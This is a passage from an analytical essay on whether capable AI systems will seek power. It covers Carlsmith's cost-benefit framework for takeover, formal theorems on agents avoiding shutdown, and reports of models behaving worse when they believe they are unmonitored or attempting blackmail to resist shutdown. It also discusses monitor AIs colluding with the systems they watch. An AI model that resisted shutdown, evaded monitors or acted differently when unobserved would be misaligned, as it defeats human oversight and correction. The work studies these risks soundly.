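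The personas in today's models are weak evidence about systems that different methods might produce several generations from now. But this uncertainty affects every forecast about such systems, including Greenblatt's. It is a reason to be less confident in a low estimate. Justifying a high estimate requires a further argument, such as Byrnes's about the limits of imitation.

### Small errors and catastrophic ones

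Amodei disputes how AI motives form, while Thorstad asks how bad those motives would have to be to endanger humanity. He examines what he calls the argument from misalignment. Its premises are that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and that such agents would probably pursue some things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

He thinks the argument uses "misaligned" in both a weak and a strong sense. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned in the weak sense. The first premise is very plausible in that sense, but nobody would expect such a small error to end in catastrophe. The second premise requires the strong sense, with errors as large as catastrophic underweighting or rapid swamping.

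Made-up figures help show how catastrophic underweighting differs from rapid swamping. Suppose the correct penalty for disempowering humanity is 1,000,000 points, and an agent would gain 1,000 points by doing it. An agent that sets the penalty 10 per cent too low, at 900,000, still leaves people alone. In catastrophic underweighting, the agent sets the penalty so low, at 500 for example, that the 1,000-point gain outweighs it. In rapid swamping, the agent can have the penalty exactly right, but it values the gain at more than 1,000,000.

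Rapid swamping makes the line between slight and serious errors less clear than the green tea example suggests. An agent might value each cup at only a thousandth of a point, with no upper limit. If taking control would let it arrange two billion extra cups, which people could still drink after being disempowered, it would gain 2,000,000 points and the penalty would no longer deter it. The error about each cup is tiny. The harm comes from the missing limit combined with the agent's reach, which grows with its capabilities. Thorstad is right that slight misalignment doesn't imply catastrophe, but whether an error is slight depends both on how far each value is from the right one and on how the agent's values add up over very large quantities.

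Thorstad then asks why anyone should expect errors this large. One suggested reason is that developers reward the wrong thing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible, which gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments on them. Thorstad replies that this worry would be natural if people had to write a machine's goals as simple formulas. But language models already understand a good deal about morality and what people mean, he argues, so a superintelligent system need not receive its goals so crudely.

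Another suggested reason is that a goal that works in training may go wrong elsewhere. In one experiment, an agent learned to open chests with keys in a setting with many chests and few keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects such mistakes, like people's, to become rarer and less extreme as systems learn from a wider range of situations. He adds that no known example comes close to the scale of error the argument requires, and that many of the examples involve very simple systems.

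His reply about scale accurately reports what researchers have found, but it is less useful as a forecast, because the simple agents in these experiments had no opportunity to do anything catastrophic. Even if mistakes become less frequent, as predicted, a rare mistake by a very capable system could still be a large one.

### What GPT-4o's answers show

To support his claim about moral understanding, Thorstad put Russell's case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he described as far from the best. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours to speed up its research. It answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and eradicate suffering. When he asked about collecting keys and ignoring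 chests, it answered that this was a poor strategy because the game gave points for opening chests.

The answers are good evidence against one version of Russell's story, in which the machine takes an instruction literally because it cannot tell what people meant. They are much weaker evidence about what a model would do. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that a system can know what "harmlessness" means without being motivated by it, like a genie that understands a wish but does not care. GPT-4o showed that it could recognise the right answer, but a system with bad motives could do so too.

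The form of the questions also made them easy. Thorstad named the atrocity and asked for an opinion on it, whereas an agent working on a long task would have to notice that one of its steps was an atrocity. The question about keys stated the correct goal, so it couldn't test for the failure in the original experiment, where the agent went wrong because its training never made clear which of two goals was correct. GPT-4o also had nothing to gain from infecting anyone and no means of doing it.

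Crawford refused to treat a model's professed liking for wealth as evidence of what it would plan, because models repeat the kinds of things people write. Anyone who accepts this reason must also discount reassuring answers, such as a model's statement that it is wrong to give everyone cancer, because people write that too.

There is direct evidence that a model can behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. When researchers altered a model's internals so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. A model's polite answer to a philosopher's question may therefore be weak evidence of how it would act in an unsupervised job. Its actions would be much better evidence if something were at stake and it saw no sign of a test.

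### Unlikely, or only unproven

Scepticism about power-seeking often means either that capable agents probably won't seek power over people or that nobody has shown that they will. The second view is compatible with almost any probability of power-seeking, because an argument can fail even if its conclusion is true.

Thorstad's official conclusion is that, at the very least, the leading arguments do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Some of his remarks go further and need their own support, such as his prediction that mistakes will narrow as systems learn more. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* similarly criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book for relying on parables and analogies and offering no theory that data could refute. If this criticism is right, the book gives us little reason to expect disaster, but the criticism does not give us a reason to expect safety.

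Crawford holds both conclusions. He says the evidence does not prove that power-seeking will never appear. He also makes a positive claim about the danger, that a trained professional can use AI safely, which rests mostly on his argument from incentives. He ends by denying that power-seeking is certain to arise in every sufficiently advanced system. Hardly anyone disagrees, since that certainty would mean that no method could prevent power-seeking, even in principle.

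Amodei is harder to classify because he is concerned about AI in general, though his prior about power-seeking in particular is fairly weak. He denies that reasoning from first principles can show that misalignment is probable, and he gives reasons to think one route to it is less likely than the pessimists believe. But he adds in a footnote that the flaws in the simple story should make us more worried about behaviour that nobody has anticipated.

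The difference between the two conclusions affects who has to prove what. Harlan Stewart, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, accuses Amodei of reversing the burden of proof by asking for certainty of disaster before a developer changes course, when the developer should have to show that its project is safe. The accusation is only partly fair, because Amodei says that a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to make significant sacrifices. He wants stronger evidence before governments impose heavy burdens on everybody else. Thorstad goes further and says that even the present level of international concern needs a correspondingly strong argument. All three could agree on every fact about today's models and still disagree about what to do while the question remains open.

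## The view that it depends on motives, options and chances of success

Joe Carlsmith takes power-seeking AI more seriously than Crawford does. He thinks whether an agent seeks power depends on what it wants, what options it has and how likely it is to succeed, not just on whether power would be useful to it. Carlsmith is a philosopher who spent almost seven years at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, much of it working on AI risk. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. Writing about the move, he said his worry about catastrophe from misaligned AI was substantially above the median at the company.

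### The 2021 report

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, finished in April 2021, is about AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. The report divides the path from such systems to catastrophe into six premises about the years up to 2070. It gives each premise a probability that assumes any earlier premises are true.

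| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
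| That outcome destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. He warned readers not to rely on the exact figures. Low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. Nate Soares agreed in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the risk was at least 5 per cent, but thought the number was much too low.

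The 5 per cent is a forecast of what will happen by a certain date, so it also accounts for the chance that technical progress is slow or that people correct the problem in time. It is therefore not a prior about power-seeking in the sense defined earlier. Someone who took the first premise for granted would get about 8 per cent with the same views on how agents behave.

The third premise is closest to the dispute over priors. Carlsmith gave it a probability of only 40 per cent, partly because penalising visible power-seeking in training might remove much of it. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before deployment, unless they were good at deceiving their developers.

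Carlsmith later criticised the report for leaving the idea of instrumental convergence too vague. Like Thorstad, he now distinguishes between having some incentive to seek power and having enough to act on it. Carlsmith posted rough notes on a more precise framework in autumn 2024 and revised them in an essay of February 2025, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*

### Agency, motivation and incentive

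The essay sets out three kinds of prerequisite for the power-seeking that worries people most. One kind concerns agency. An agent must be able to plan, and its plans must drive what it does. A language model, for example, may write a decent business plan without choosing its words by predicting their effects. The agent must also stick to its plans, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and soon stops. And it must consider a plan that involves seeking power.

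An agent's failure to consider such a plan is more reassuring if the agent would have rejected it anyway. Many employees never think of embezzling money and would reject the idea if they did. A sociopath who feels no guilt might fail to rob an elderly neighbour only because he hasn't noticed that he could profit from it. If an AI resembles the sociopath, people are safe only as long as it keeps overlooking plans that would serve its own goals.

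An agent has a motive to seek power only if it cares about some outcome in the world over a long enough period to gain power and use it. Stolen computing capacity might help with a coding task, for example, but an agent that has to finish in ten minutes may have no time to steal any.

Carlsmith expects capable agents to meet these conditions, or something close to them, because companies want AI that can run a business or a scientific experiment. He is less sure how far ahead such agents will look. Many useful tasks are short, and he sees no strong commercial reason to build an AI that cares about the unlimited future. But an AI could come to care about it by accident, for instance if it interprets an instruction to avoid harm as including harm in the distant future.

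The incentive prerequisite is met when seeking power is the agent's best option, given everything it cares about. Carlsmith thinks the case for expecting this is much less clear, even for superintelligent agents.

### When seeking power pays

To analyse incentives, Carlsmith compares an agent's best plan for seeking power with its best plan that does not involve doing so. We can write the comparison as an inequality, in which the agent seeks power when

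*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* − *M* > *A*

Here *p* is the agent's estimate of its chance of success, *S* is the value it places on succeeding, and *F* is the value it places on trying and failing. *M* is its aversion to the means it would have to use, and *A* is the value of its best acceptable alternative. Carlsmith calls the attitudes behind *S*, *F*, *M* and *A* ambition, failure aversion, inhibition and satisfaction. He does not assume that agents strictly calculate expected values, so the inequality simplifies his framework.

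His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She would have to lie as well as steal, and she thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she will have to live abroad under a false name, and if she fails, the police may catch her.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *S* is 100, *F* is −50, *M* is 10 and *A*, the value of keeping her job, is 60. With a 50 per cent chance of success, the left-hand side is 50 − 25 − 10, or 15, which is less than 60, so she keeps her job. Stealing would be the better option only if her chance of success were above 80 per cent. If she disliked lying and stealing so much that *M* was 40, stealing would be no better than keeping her job even if she were certain to succeed.

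Better security and monitoring lower the agent's estimate of its chance of success (*p*), while greater ability raises it. An overconfident agent may try to gain power even when it is unlikely to succeed. If people stop it, they at least learn that they have a problem.

**The value of success (*S*)** depends on what the agent would control afterwards. *S* is lower if winning would wreck the infrastructure the agent needs, or if the agent would have to share power with other AIs that want different things. It is also lower, relative to *A*, if the agent gains less from each additional unit of what it wants.

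**Value of failure (*F*).** Some failures are mild, such as a failed break-in that nobody notices. Others might end in shutdown or retraining. Developers could deter an AI by making failure worse for it, but Carlsmith is extremely wary of punishment, for both ethical and practical reasons.

**Aversion to the means (*M*).** An agent may have rules against lying, stealing or copying itself to another computer, or it may dislike the effort involved. Training might strengthen its rules, but developers cannot make a useful AI averse to every kind of power, because an AI that runs a company, for example, has to be willing to gain some kinds of power for it. Some inhibitions may also resemble phobias, which the agent would get rid of if it could.

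**Best acceptable alternative (*A*).** Developers can raise *A* by giving the agent work or circumstances that it likes better. A bad alternative makes even a risky attempt attractive. If the employee expects her company to fire her next week and report her to the police for something else, *A* might be −45. The same theft would then be worth attempting at any chance of success above 10 per cent.

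### Shaping motives and shaping options

Carlsmith distinguishes motivation control, which shapes what an agent wants, from option control, which shapes what it can do and what would happen if it did. Most terms in the inequality depend on both. The value of failure, for instance, depends on what people do to an agent they catch and on how much the agent minds. The chance of success depends mainly on the agent's options, though the agent may misjudge it.

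Societies prevent crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. Carlsmith thinks AI safety research has paid too much attention to two extremes. One is trying to build an AI that developers could trust with any amount of power, a standard he doubts any human would meet. The other is trying to build security that would hold even if the AI had the worst possible motives.

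Between these extremes, developers can combine two imperfect methods. Suppose the employee's chance of success is 90 per cent, so that the left-hand side is 75 and the theft pays. Better security that cut her chance to 85 per cent would not stop her alone, nor would a stronger conscience that raised *M* from 10 to 20. Together they bring the left-hand side down to 57.5, just below the value of her job. This works only while both measures keep some effect, which is harder to guarantee against an agent much more intelligent than the people restraining it.

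### The assumption of easy takeover

According to Carlsmith, the classic arguments for expecting power-seeking focus on a superintelligent agent with a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. Carlsmith thinks they depend on a slightly stronger assumption, that the agent could take over the world very easily and by many different routes.

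If takeover is easy, *p* is close to 1 and the agent hardly needs to consider failure. If there are many routes, the agent can probably find one that avoids whatever it is averse to, so *M* is small. When both conditions hold, the inequality reduces to *S* > *A*, and an agent with even a slight use for the world would prefer to take it over. The philosopher Christian Tarsney's mathematical work also treats agents within reach of near-absolute power as a special case.

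Bostrom's story of an AI that takes over the world to make sure it has made a single paperclip depends on this assumption. Suppose the AI is already 99.9 per cent sure that the paperclip exists, that taking over would make it completely sure, and that people would destroy the paperclip if the attempt failed. If being certain of the paperclip is worth 1 and losing it is worth 0, then *A* is 0.999, and the AI should expect to gain from the attempt only if its chance of success is above 99.9 per cent.

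The table shows how much the result can change with ability when motives stay the same. The numbers are again invented, with *S* at 100 and *F* at −50 throughout.

| Agent | *p* | *M* | *A* | Left-hand side | Seeks power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate ability | 0.5 | 30 | 60 | −5 | No |
| Same motives, overwhelming ability | 0.99 | 2 | 60 | 96.5 | Yes |
| Overwhelming ability, but strong inhibitions about every route | 0.99 | 50 | 60 | 48.5 | No |
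| Overwhelming ability, but very satisfied with its alternative | 0.99 | 2 | 98 | 96.5 | No |

The agents in the first two rows want the same things. The more capable one has a lower *M* only because it has more routes available. People who agree about the motives that training produces will therefore still have a weak prior if they imagine the agent in the first row and a strong one if they imagine the agent in the second.

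Both priors include the condition "if it could succeed", which can hide this difference because it covers an agent with a 50 per cent chance of success as well as one with a 99 per cent chance. Carlsmith points out that training might well leave an AI uninterested in a 1 per cent chance of taking over the world if the attempt required a lot of lying, stealing and murder. People comparing their priors therefore need to say how capable an agent they have in mind.

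They may still disagree after doing so. Byrnes expects a ruthless agent with almost no inhibitions at any level of ability, so for him *M* is low in every row. An agent with Thorstad's scruples about robbing banks would belong in the third row. This part of the dispute is about motives, and assumptions about capability cannot settle it.

### If the agent is strong enough

People who strongly expect capable AI to seek power can reply that these complications only delay the danger. If AI keeps improving, they can argue, some agent will eventually be so capable that it need not worry about failure and can get round its inhibitions. For example, an AI with a firm rule against lying might find a way to mislead people that its concept of lying does not cover, which researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. A good alternative to taking over the world may also deter such an agent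 less, because after a takeover it could often still do whatever it would have done otherwise.

Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence would have a decisive advantage if AI capabilities rose extremely fast. His best guess is that even a minimal superintelligence could easily escape from today's security. But he thinks that by the time one arrives, slightly weaker AIs will probably have spent time improving security, some may monitor the new system, and rival projects will have powerful AIs of their own. He is also unsure how much advantage a superintelligence would have over large numbers of fast AIs that are only somewhat better than people.

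These defences could keep *p* well below 1, but they rely on other AIs that may also be dangerous. The monitors could join the system they are supposed to watch, or several AIs could separately stop following instructions. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about preventing a single AI from gaining a decisive advantage, but he thinks it will be much harder to avoid depending on the restraint of AIs as a group. A group would have to coordinate and divide the gains, which lowers *S* for each member. But AIs with similar training could fail together, as Amodei warns.

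Carlsmith's other answer is that if developers had good control over an AI's inhibitions, they could go well beyond a rule against lying. They could make the AI averse to manipulating people, to hacking, to any step that people would not approve of, and to taking over the world. An aversion to takeover itself is especially hard to get around because it applies to every way of taking over.

Such motives might not have to be perfect. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that they apply mainly to actions, so an AI only has to reject the opportunities for power it actually meets. It does not need long-term goals that people would be happy for it to pursue without limit. Similarly, image classifiers can be reliable enough to use even though they misclassify some odd pictures that would not fool a person. Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such restraint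 in AIs that are more intelligent than people and have strange motives.

This answer also assumes that the inhibitions are real. If training against lying teaches an AI only to avoid getting caught, as Byrnes fears, the training has lowered *F* but left *M* at zero. While *p* is low, that AI may behave like one with a genuine aversion to lying, so tests on weaker systems could easily miss the difference. As *p* approaches 1, the fear of getting caught stops mattering, and only a genuine aversion would still hold the agent back.

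## What the mathematical results on power-seeking prove

We can use Carlsmith's inequality to predict what an agent will do only if we know what it values. Several mathematical papers study how much we can predict without that knowledge. They calculate how many goals, out of a large set, an agent would achieve better by avoiding shutdown or keeping its options open. People with a strong prior say that power would serve most of the motives an AI could end up with, and these papers state that claim most exactly.

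### Counting reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) proves the best-known of these results. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A reward function gives each state a number. A discount rate between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count, and near 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible. The paper uses optimal policies as a stand-in for highly intelligent agents.

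It defines the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, on average, across many reward functions:

power(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *γ* is the discount rate, *V*(*s*) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect from state *s* onwards, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent cannot change where it already is. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1.

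Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or go to a junction where it can choose one of three permanent outcomes, such as tending a garden, sorting post or playing chess. We draw a value between 0 and 1 for each of the four outcomes, independently and uniformly. The shutdown state then has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

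An optimal agent takes the action that leads to the highest-valued of the four outcomes. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value, and the second action, which avoids shutdown, leads to three of them. The agent therefore avoids shutdown with a probability of 75 per cent.

Turner and colleagues get a result like this without choosing a distribution of values. They take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states. Four different values can go to four outcomes in 24 ways, and the highest lands on shutdown in 6 of them and on another outcome in 18. They say that "most" reward functions favour an action when, for every reward function, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour that action as favour the alternative. This describes the possible reward functions, not how often anyone will build an agent with each of them.

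The theorem also requires a symmetry in the environment. Once the states are relabelled, everything the agent could do after one action must have a counterpart among the things it could do after the other. Environments with irregular chance events may not meet this condition. The most widely applicable version covers agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. Such an agent tends not to stay for ever in any particular state. It may still pass through that state, as a robot might pause in the middle of a room, but it cannot pass through shutdown because there is no way out. In Pac-Man, if a ghost would eat the player immediately after a left turn, most reward functions therefore make it better to go right.

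The optimal action is not always the one that leads to more power. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3. When rewards are independent and uniform, the first action is optimal only a third of the time, because for most reward functions it is a detour. Under their definition, an agent can also have power that it could not use in practice. For example, some policy would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore offer a second definition that counts only the policies an agent knows how to find.

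"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" warns that its results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. It also suggests, as a conjecture, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### Agents that are not optimal

No trained system finds the best possible policy in a complicated world, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the result does not require one. It depends instead on the agent being retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. Suppose an agent has a setting from 1 to 6 and walks into the ghost only when the setting is 1. Changing the setting from 1 to any other number makes it survive, so it is retargetable. An agent that walks into the ghost at every setting is not retargetable.

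The result applies even to agents that don't maximize reward. In the example above, an agent that tries to get as little reward as possible also avoids shutdown in three cases out of four, because the worst outcome is as likely as the best to be one of the three at the junction. The result also covers agents that choose at random and agents that accept any outcome that is good enough. The tendency therefore comes from how many outcomes each choice can lead to, and requires neither intelligence nor ambition.

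Turner and Tadepalli also showed that if the larger set of outcomes contains *n* separate copies of the smaller set, at least *n* times as many shuffled settings favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. If the two sets never tie, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the settings favour the larger set. For three outcomes against one, this again gives three quarters. If going right opens 500 times as many options as going left, going right is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions.

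Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the link between ability and retargetability with Montezuma's Revenge, an old adventure game that is hard for AI. Far more final screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most reward functions favour leaving. But an early learning algorithm called DQN never learns to leave the room, and no change to its rewards can send it elsewhere. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, can navigate the game and is much more retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that systems at the time did not resist shutdown because they could not learn such complicated behaviour. The first claim is plausible, since a method that can train an agent for many tasks is more useful than one that can't. The second was reasonable in 2022, but Anthropic's blackmail tests show that some models have since had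 enough skill to try to resist shutdown.

In the same game, the favoured action depends on what we shuffle. The player starts with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the other four are fatal. If we shuffle rewards among the five actions, four fifths of the results favour an action that kills the player. If we shuffle them among the situations the player could end up in later, most results favour the ladder. So the theorem predicts survival only if we assume that the agent cares about later outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli regard an agent that responds only to rewards for immediate actions as less worrying, though also less useful.

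### Agents that have been through training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar ask whether the argument still holds for goals that fit an agent's training. They consider a trained agent in a new situation where it could be shut down. Many different goals would have given the agent the same rewards during training, but these goals can assign different rewards in new situations.

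Any of these goals that favours shutdown can be turned into one that favours staying on by swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to. The swap changes no reward from training, so the new goal fits the training just as well. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that an agent with a goal from this set is likely to avoid shutdown.

The argument assumes that the agent can collect the shutdown reward only once and that it gives enough weight to future rewards. At a discount rate of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever totals 100, so a single reward for shutting down would have to exceed 100 for the agent to prefer it. At a discount rate of 0.5, it would have to exceed only 2. Shutdown is more attractive in Turner and colleagues' earlier model, because there the agent keeps receiving the reward for being off at every later step.

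This brings the mathematics somewhat closer to real systems. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, points out that the result is an argument, not an experiment, and that it replaces the idealised assumption that agents are optimal with another idealised assumption, that a trained agent has acquired some goal consistent with its training. Many goals may fit the training equally well, but training may be more likely to produce some of them than others. For example, it might favour simple goals or goals like those people describe in text.

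### Trained goals are not random draws

The 75 per cent figure came from drawing all four values from one distribution. The table keeps the same agent and outcomes but changes how the values are generated. All draws are independent and uniform within the range given.

| How the four values arise | Chance that the agent avoids shutdown |
|---|---|
| All four between 0 and 1 | 75% |
| Shutdown between 0 and 2, the others between 0 and 1 | 37.5% |
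| Shutdown between 0 and 0.5, the others between 0 and 1 | About 97% |
| Shutdown between 0 and 1, the others all sharing one value between 0 and 1 | 50% |

The second row might describe an agent that learned in training to value accepting shutdown, and the third an agent rewarded in training only for finishing tasks. The agent in the last row values the three activities equally, so having all three available is no better for it than having one.

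Turner and colleagues' theorem holds in every row. For any set of four different values in the second row, three quarters of the shuffled versions still favour avoiding shutdown. But this process produces the original values more often than it produces most of the shuffled versions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some versions more likely than others, but they add that it may be hard to find versions that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.

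Thorstad makes a similar objection with an example in which he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. He might value these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. If we shuffle those values among the outcomes, a crime comes out best three times in four, just as avoiding shutdown did. This doesn't mean Thorstad was lucky to turn out law-abiding, because he could not easily have had the shuffled values. Adding more possible crimes would not change that.

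The objection succeeds against anyone who treats a count of possible goals as a probability, but it does not show which goals training will produce. Thorstad expects a superintelligent agent to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity, even if its training data and its ability to learn about morality are far from perfect. This is a forecast about training, and it needs evidence just as the opposite forecast does.

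### How finely to divide the outcomes

The count also depends on what is treated as a separate outcome. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, which an agent can never leave but where it can move freely among many harmless internal states, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine such states and the junction still offers three other outcomes, the best of the twelve is in Dreamland in nine cases out of twelve. The same reasoning that implied 75 per cent of agents would avoid shutdown now implies that 75 per cent would enter Dreamland.

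If this prediction is right, developers have an easy way to make agents harmless. But it may be wrong, because a clever agent might see that the nine states are much the same and value them alike. In that case, we cannot predict how agents behave by counting states, and the case for expecting them to avoid shutdown is weaker too.

A defender of the theorem could reply that the outcomes open to a working agent differ in ways many agents would care about, unlike different ways of counting sheep. That seems right for most agents people would want to build, but it assumes something about what agents care about, and the theorem was meant to work without such an assumption.

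### From avoiding shutdown to taking power

Even a good estimate of how many agents avoid shutdown would not show that they would disempower humanity. The agent in the four-outcome example avoids shutdown to tend a garden. More power, in Turner and colleagues' sense, puts an agent in a better position to do whatever it wants, which might be to benefit humanity or save the whales. Thorstad argues that the theorem helps at a later stage of the argument, by explaining why people could not simply switch off an agent that was already trying to take control.

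This criticism of the step to catastrophe is fair, but the theorem is still relevant to more modest power-seeking. An agent that stops its operators from switching it off is already keeping power they did not intend it to have.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also used decision theory to study agents with random desires, and he found less convergence than Bostrom claimed. Clark reports that Gallow found biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards choices that leave more choices for later. He found no bias towards survival, and concluded that we should give no better than even odds that such an agent will promote its own survival. The biases he found are only tendencies, and he argues that they depend on how we specify the distribution of desires.

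Gallow's conclusion about survival differs from Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown because the two rest on different assumptions. Turner and colleagues assume that a surviving agent can reach more outcomes than one that has been shut down. Where that is true, the bias towards later choices that Gallow describes should favour survival too.

Neither bias amounts to a preference for power in general. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humanity could close off options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. Preferring to keep options open also differs from trying to maximize the chance that they stay open. An agent with that preference might decline to sign a restrictive contract, while an agent trying to maximize that chance would want to disarm anyone who might ever restrict it. Gallow concludes that we cannot show agents will seek power in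 any troubling sense without assuming more about what they are like and what they want.

### Tarsney's general version

The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to state what is right about the idea without relying on a particular model of the world. The earlier theorems make quite specific assumptions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, for example, divide the environment into regions, set rules for how each region changes and produces new resources, and have the agent allocate resources among them. Turner and colleagues assume that an agent's rewards add up over time.

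Tarsney instead uses decision trees, in which an agent's choices and chance events lead to one of a fixed set of final outcomes. Each strategy the agent could follow from a given point in the tree gives those outcomes a set of probabilities, which he calls a lottery. The agent has more power at that point when it has a larger set of lotteries to choose from. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, though he is sceptical of arguments that every sufficiently capable agent must do so.

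Tarsney represents complete ignorance about an agent's final goals by drawing its utility function at random, under three conditions. Swapping the utilities of any outcomes must not change how likely the function is. Every region of possible utility functions must have nonzero probability. Agents that value all outcomes equally must have zero probability, because they effectively have no goals.

He then distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence for an agent choosing between a more powerful position and a less powerful one. Convergence is weak if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, strict if it is more likely to, and absolute if it does so with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

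Whether power is a convergent goal depends on what makes one set of lotteries "larger" than another. Tarsney tries four definitions.

| Definition of more power | What the stronger position offers | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery in the weaker position, and some others | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery in the weaker position, with room to adjust it in any direction | Absolute |
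| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, once we relabel the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, once we relabel the outcomes | Strict |

Inclusion gives strict convergence because extra options never make a rational agent worse off and sometimes make it better off. Convergence isn't absolute, because an agent whose favourite lottery is available in both positions is indifferent between them. Under interiority, the agent can always do a little better by moving some probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Money or computing capacity might give an agent this kind of power by raising its chances of success at whatever it tries to do.

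The relabelled versions cover cases like the four-outcome example, where shutdown is not one of the outcomes at the junction but becomes one if we swap it with the garden. Permuted inclusion gives only weak convergence because the extra options may not lead any more agents to choose that side. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down offers a choice of two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). An agent that prefers A to B goes up, and one that prefers B to A goes down. A random agent is therefore equally likely to go either way, even though going down offers more lotteries.

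These results support some familiar claims about instrumental goals. If a surviving agent can always do nothing and get the same lottery it would have got by dying, then it has every option by surviving that it would have by dying. Free information can't reduce an agent's options either, since the agent can ignore it. Tarsney finds the case for acquiring resources weaker, because few resources help with every possible goal.

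Gallow had complained that power is easy to define in a way that makes its usefulness a tautology. Tarsney replies that his results are simple but still have implications for behaviour. If one position is better than another in the sense of interiority, any agent with a goal will accept some small risk of a bad outcome for a chance to reach the better one. The reply works, but it leaves open how large a risk the agent would accept. Tarsney also concedes that real choices seldom fit the first two definitions, because almost anything an agent does rules out some other option.

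### Why power cannot rank every choice

A measure that could compare any two positions would be more useful. We might, for instance, average the highest probability that an agent could give to each possible event. Tarsney proves that no such measure can work, because agents with different kinds of goals want different kinds of power.

For the case of four possible outcomes, his proof compares two positions. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

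An easily pleased agent gives three outcomes a utility of 1 and one a utility of 0. Its expected utility is 1 if it rules out the bad outcome and 5/6 if it boosts a good one, so it prefers to rule out the bad outcome. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the other three a utility of 0. Its expected utility is only 1/3 if it rules out a bad outcome but 1/2 if it boosts the good one, so it prefers to boost the good one.

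Any ranking that covers every pair of positions will fail for some distribution of goals. If it ranks the power to rule out an outcome above the power to boost one, we can choose a distribution in which nearly all agents are hard to please, and a random agent will probably choose the power to boost. The reverse ranking fails if nearly all agents are easy to please. Ranking the two as equal fails under both distributions, since agents would have to choose each position equally often. Both distributions can treat the four outcomes alike and meet all three of Tarsney's conditions, so we can't work out which position an agent will probably choose merely from our ignorance of its goals.

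Turner and colleagues' formula gives every state a power value, but only after we choose a distribution of reward functions. Their detour example shows that even then an agent may often prefer the state with the lower value. We often have to know something about the goals that training produces before we can say which of two positions gives more power in a sense that predicts behaviour.

### When near-absolute power is available

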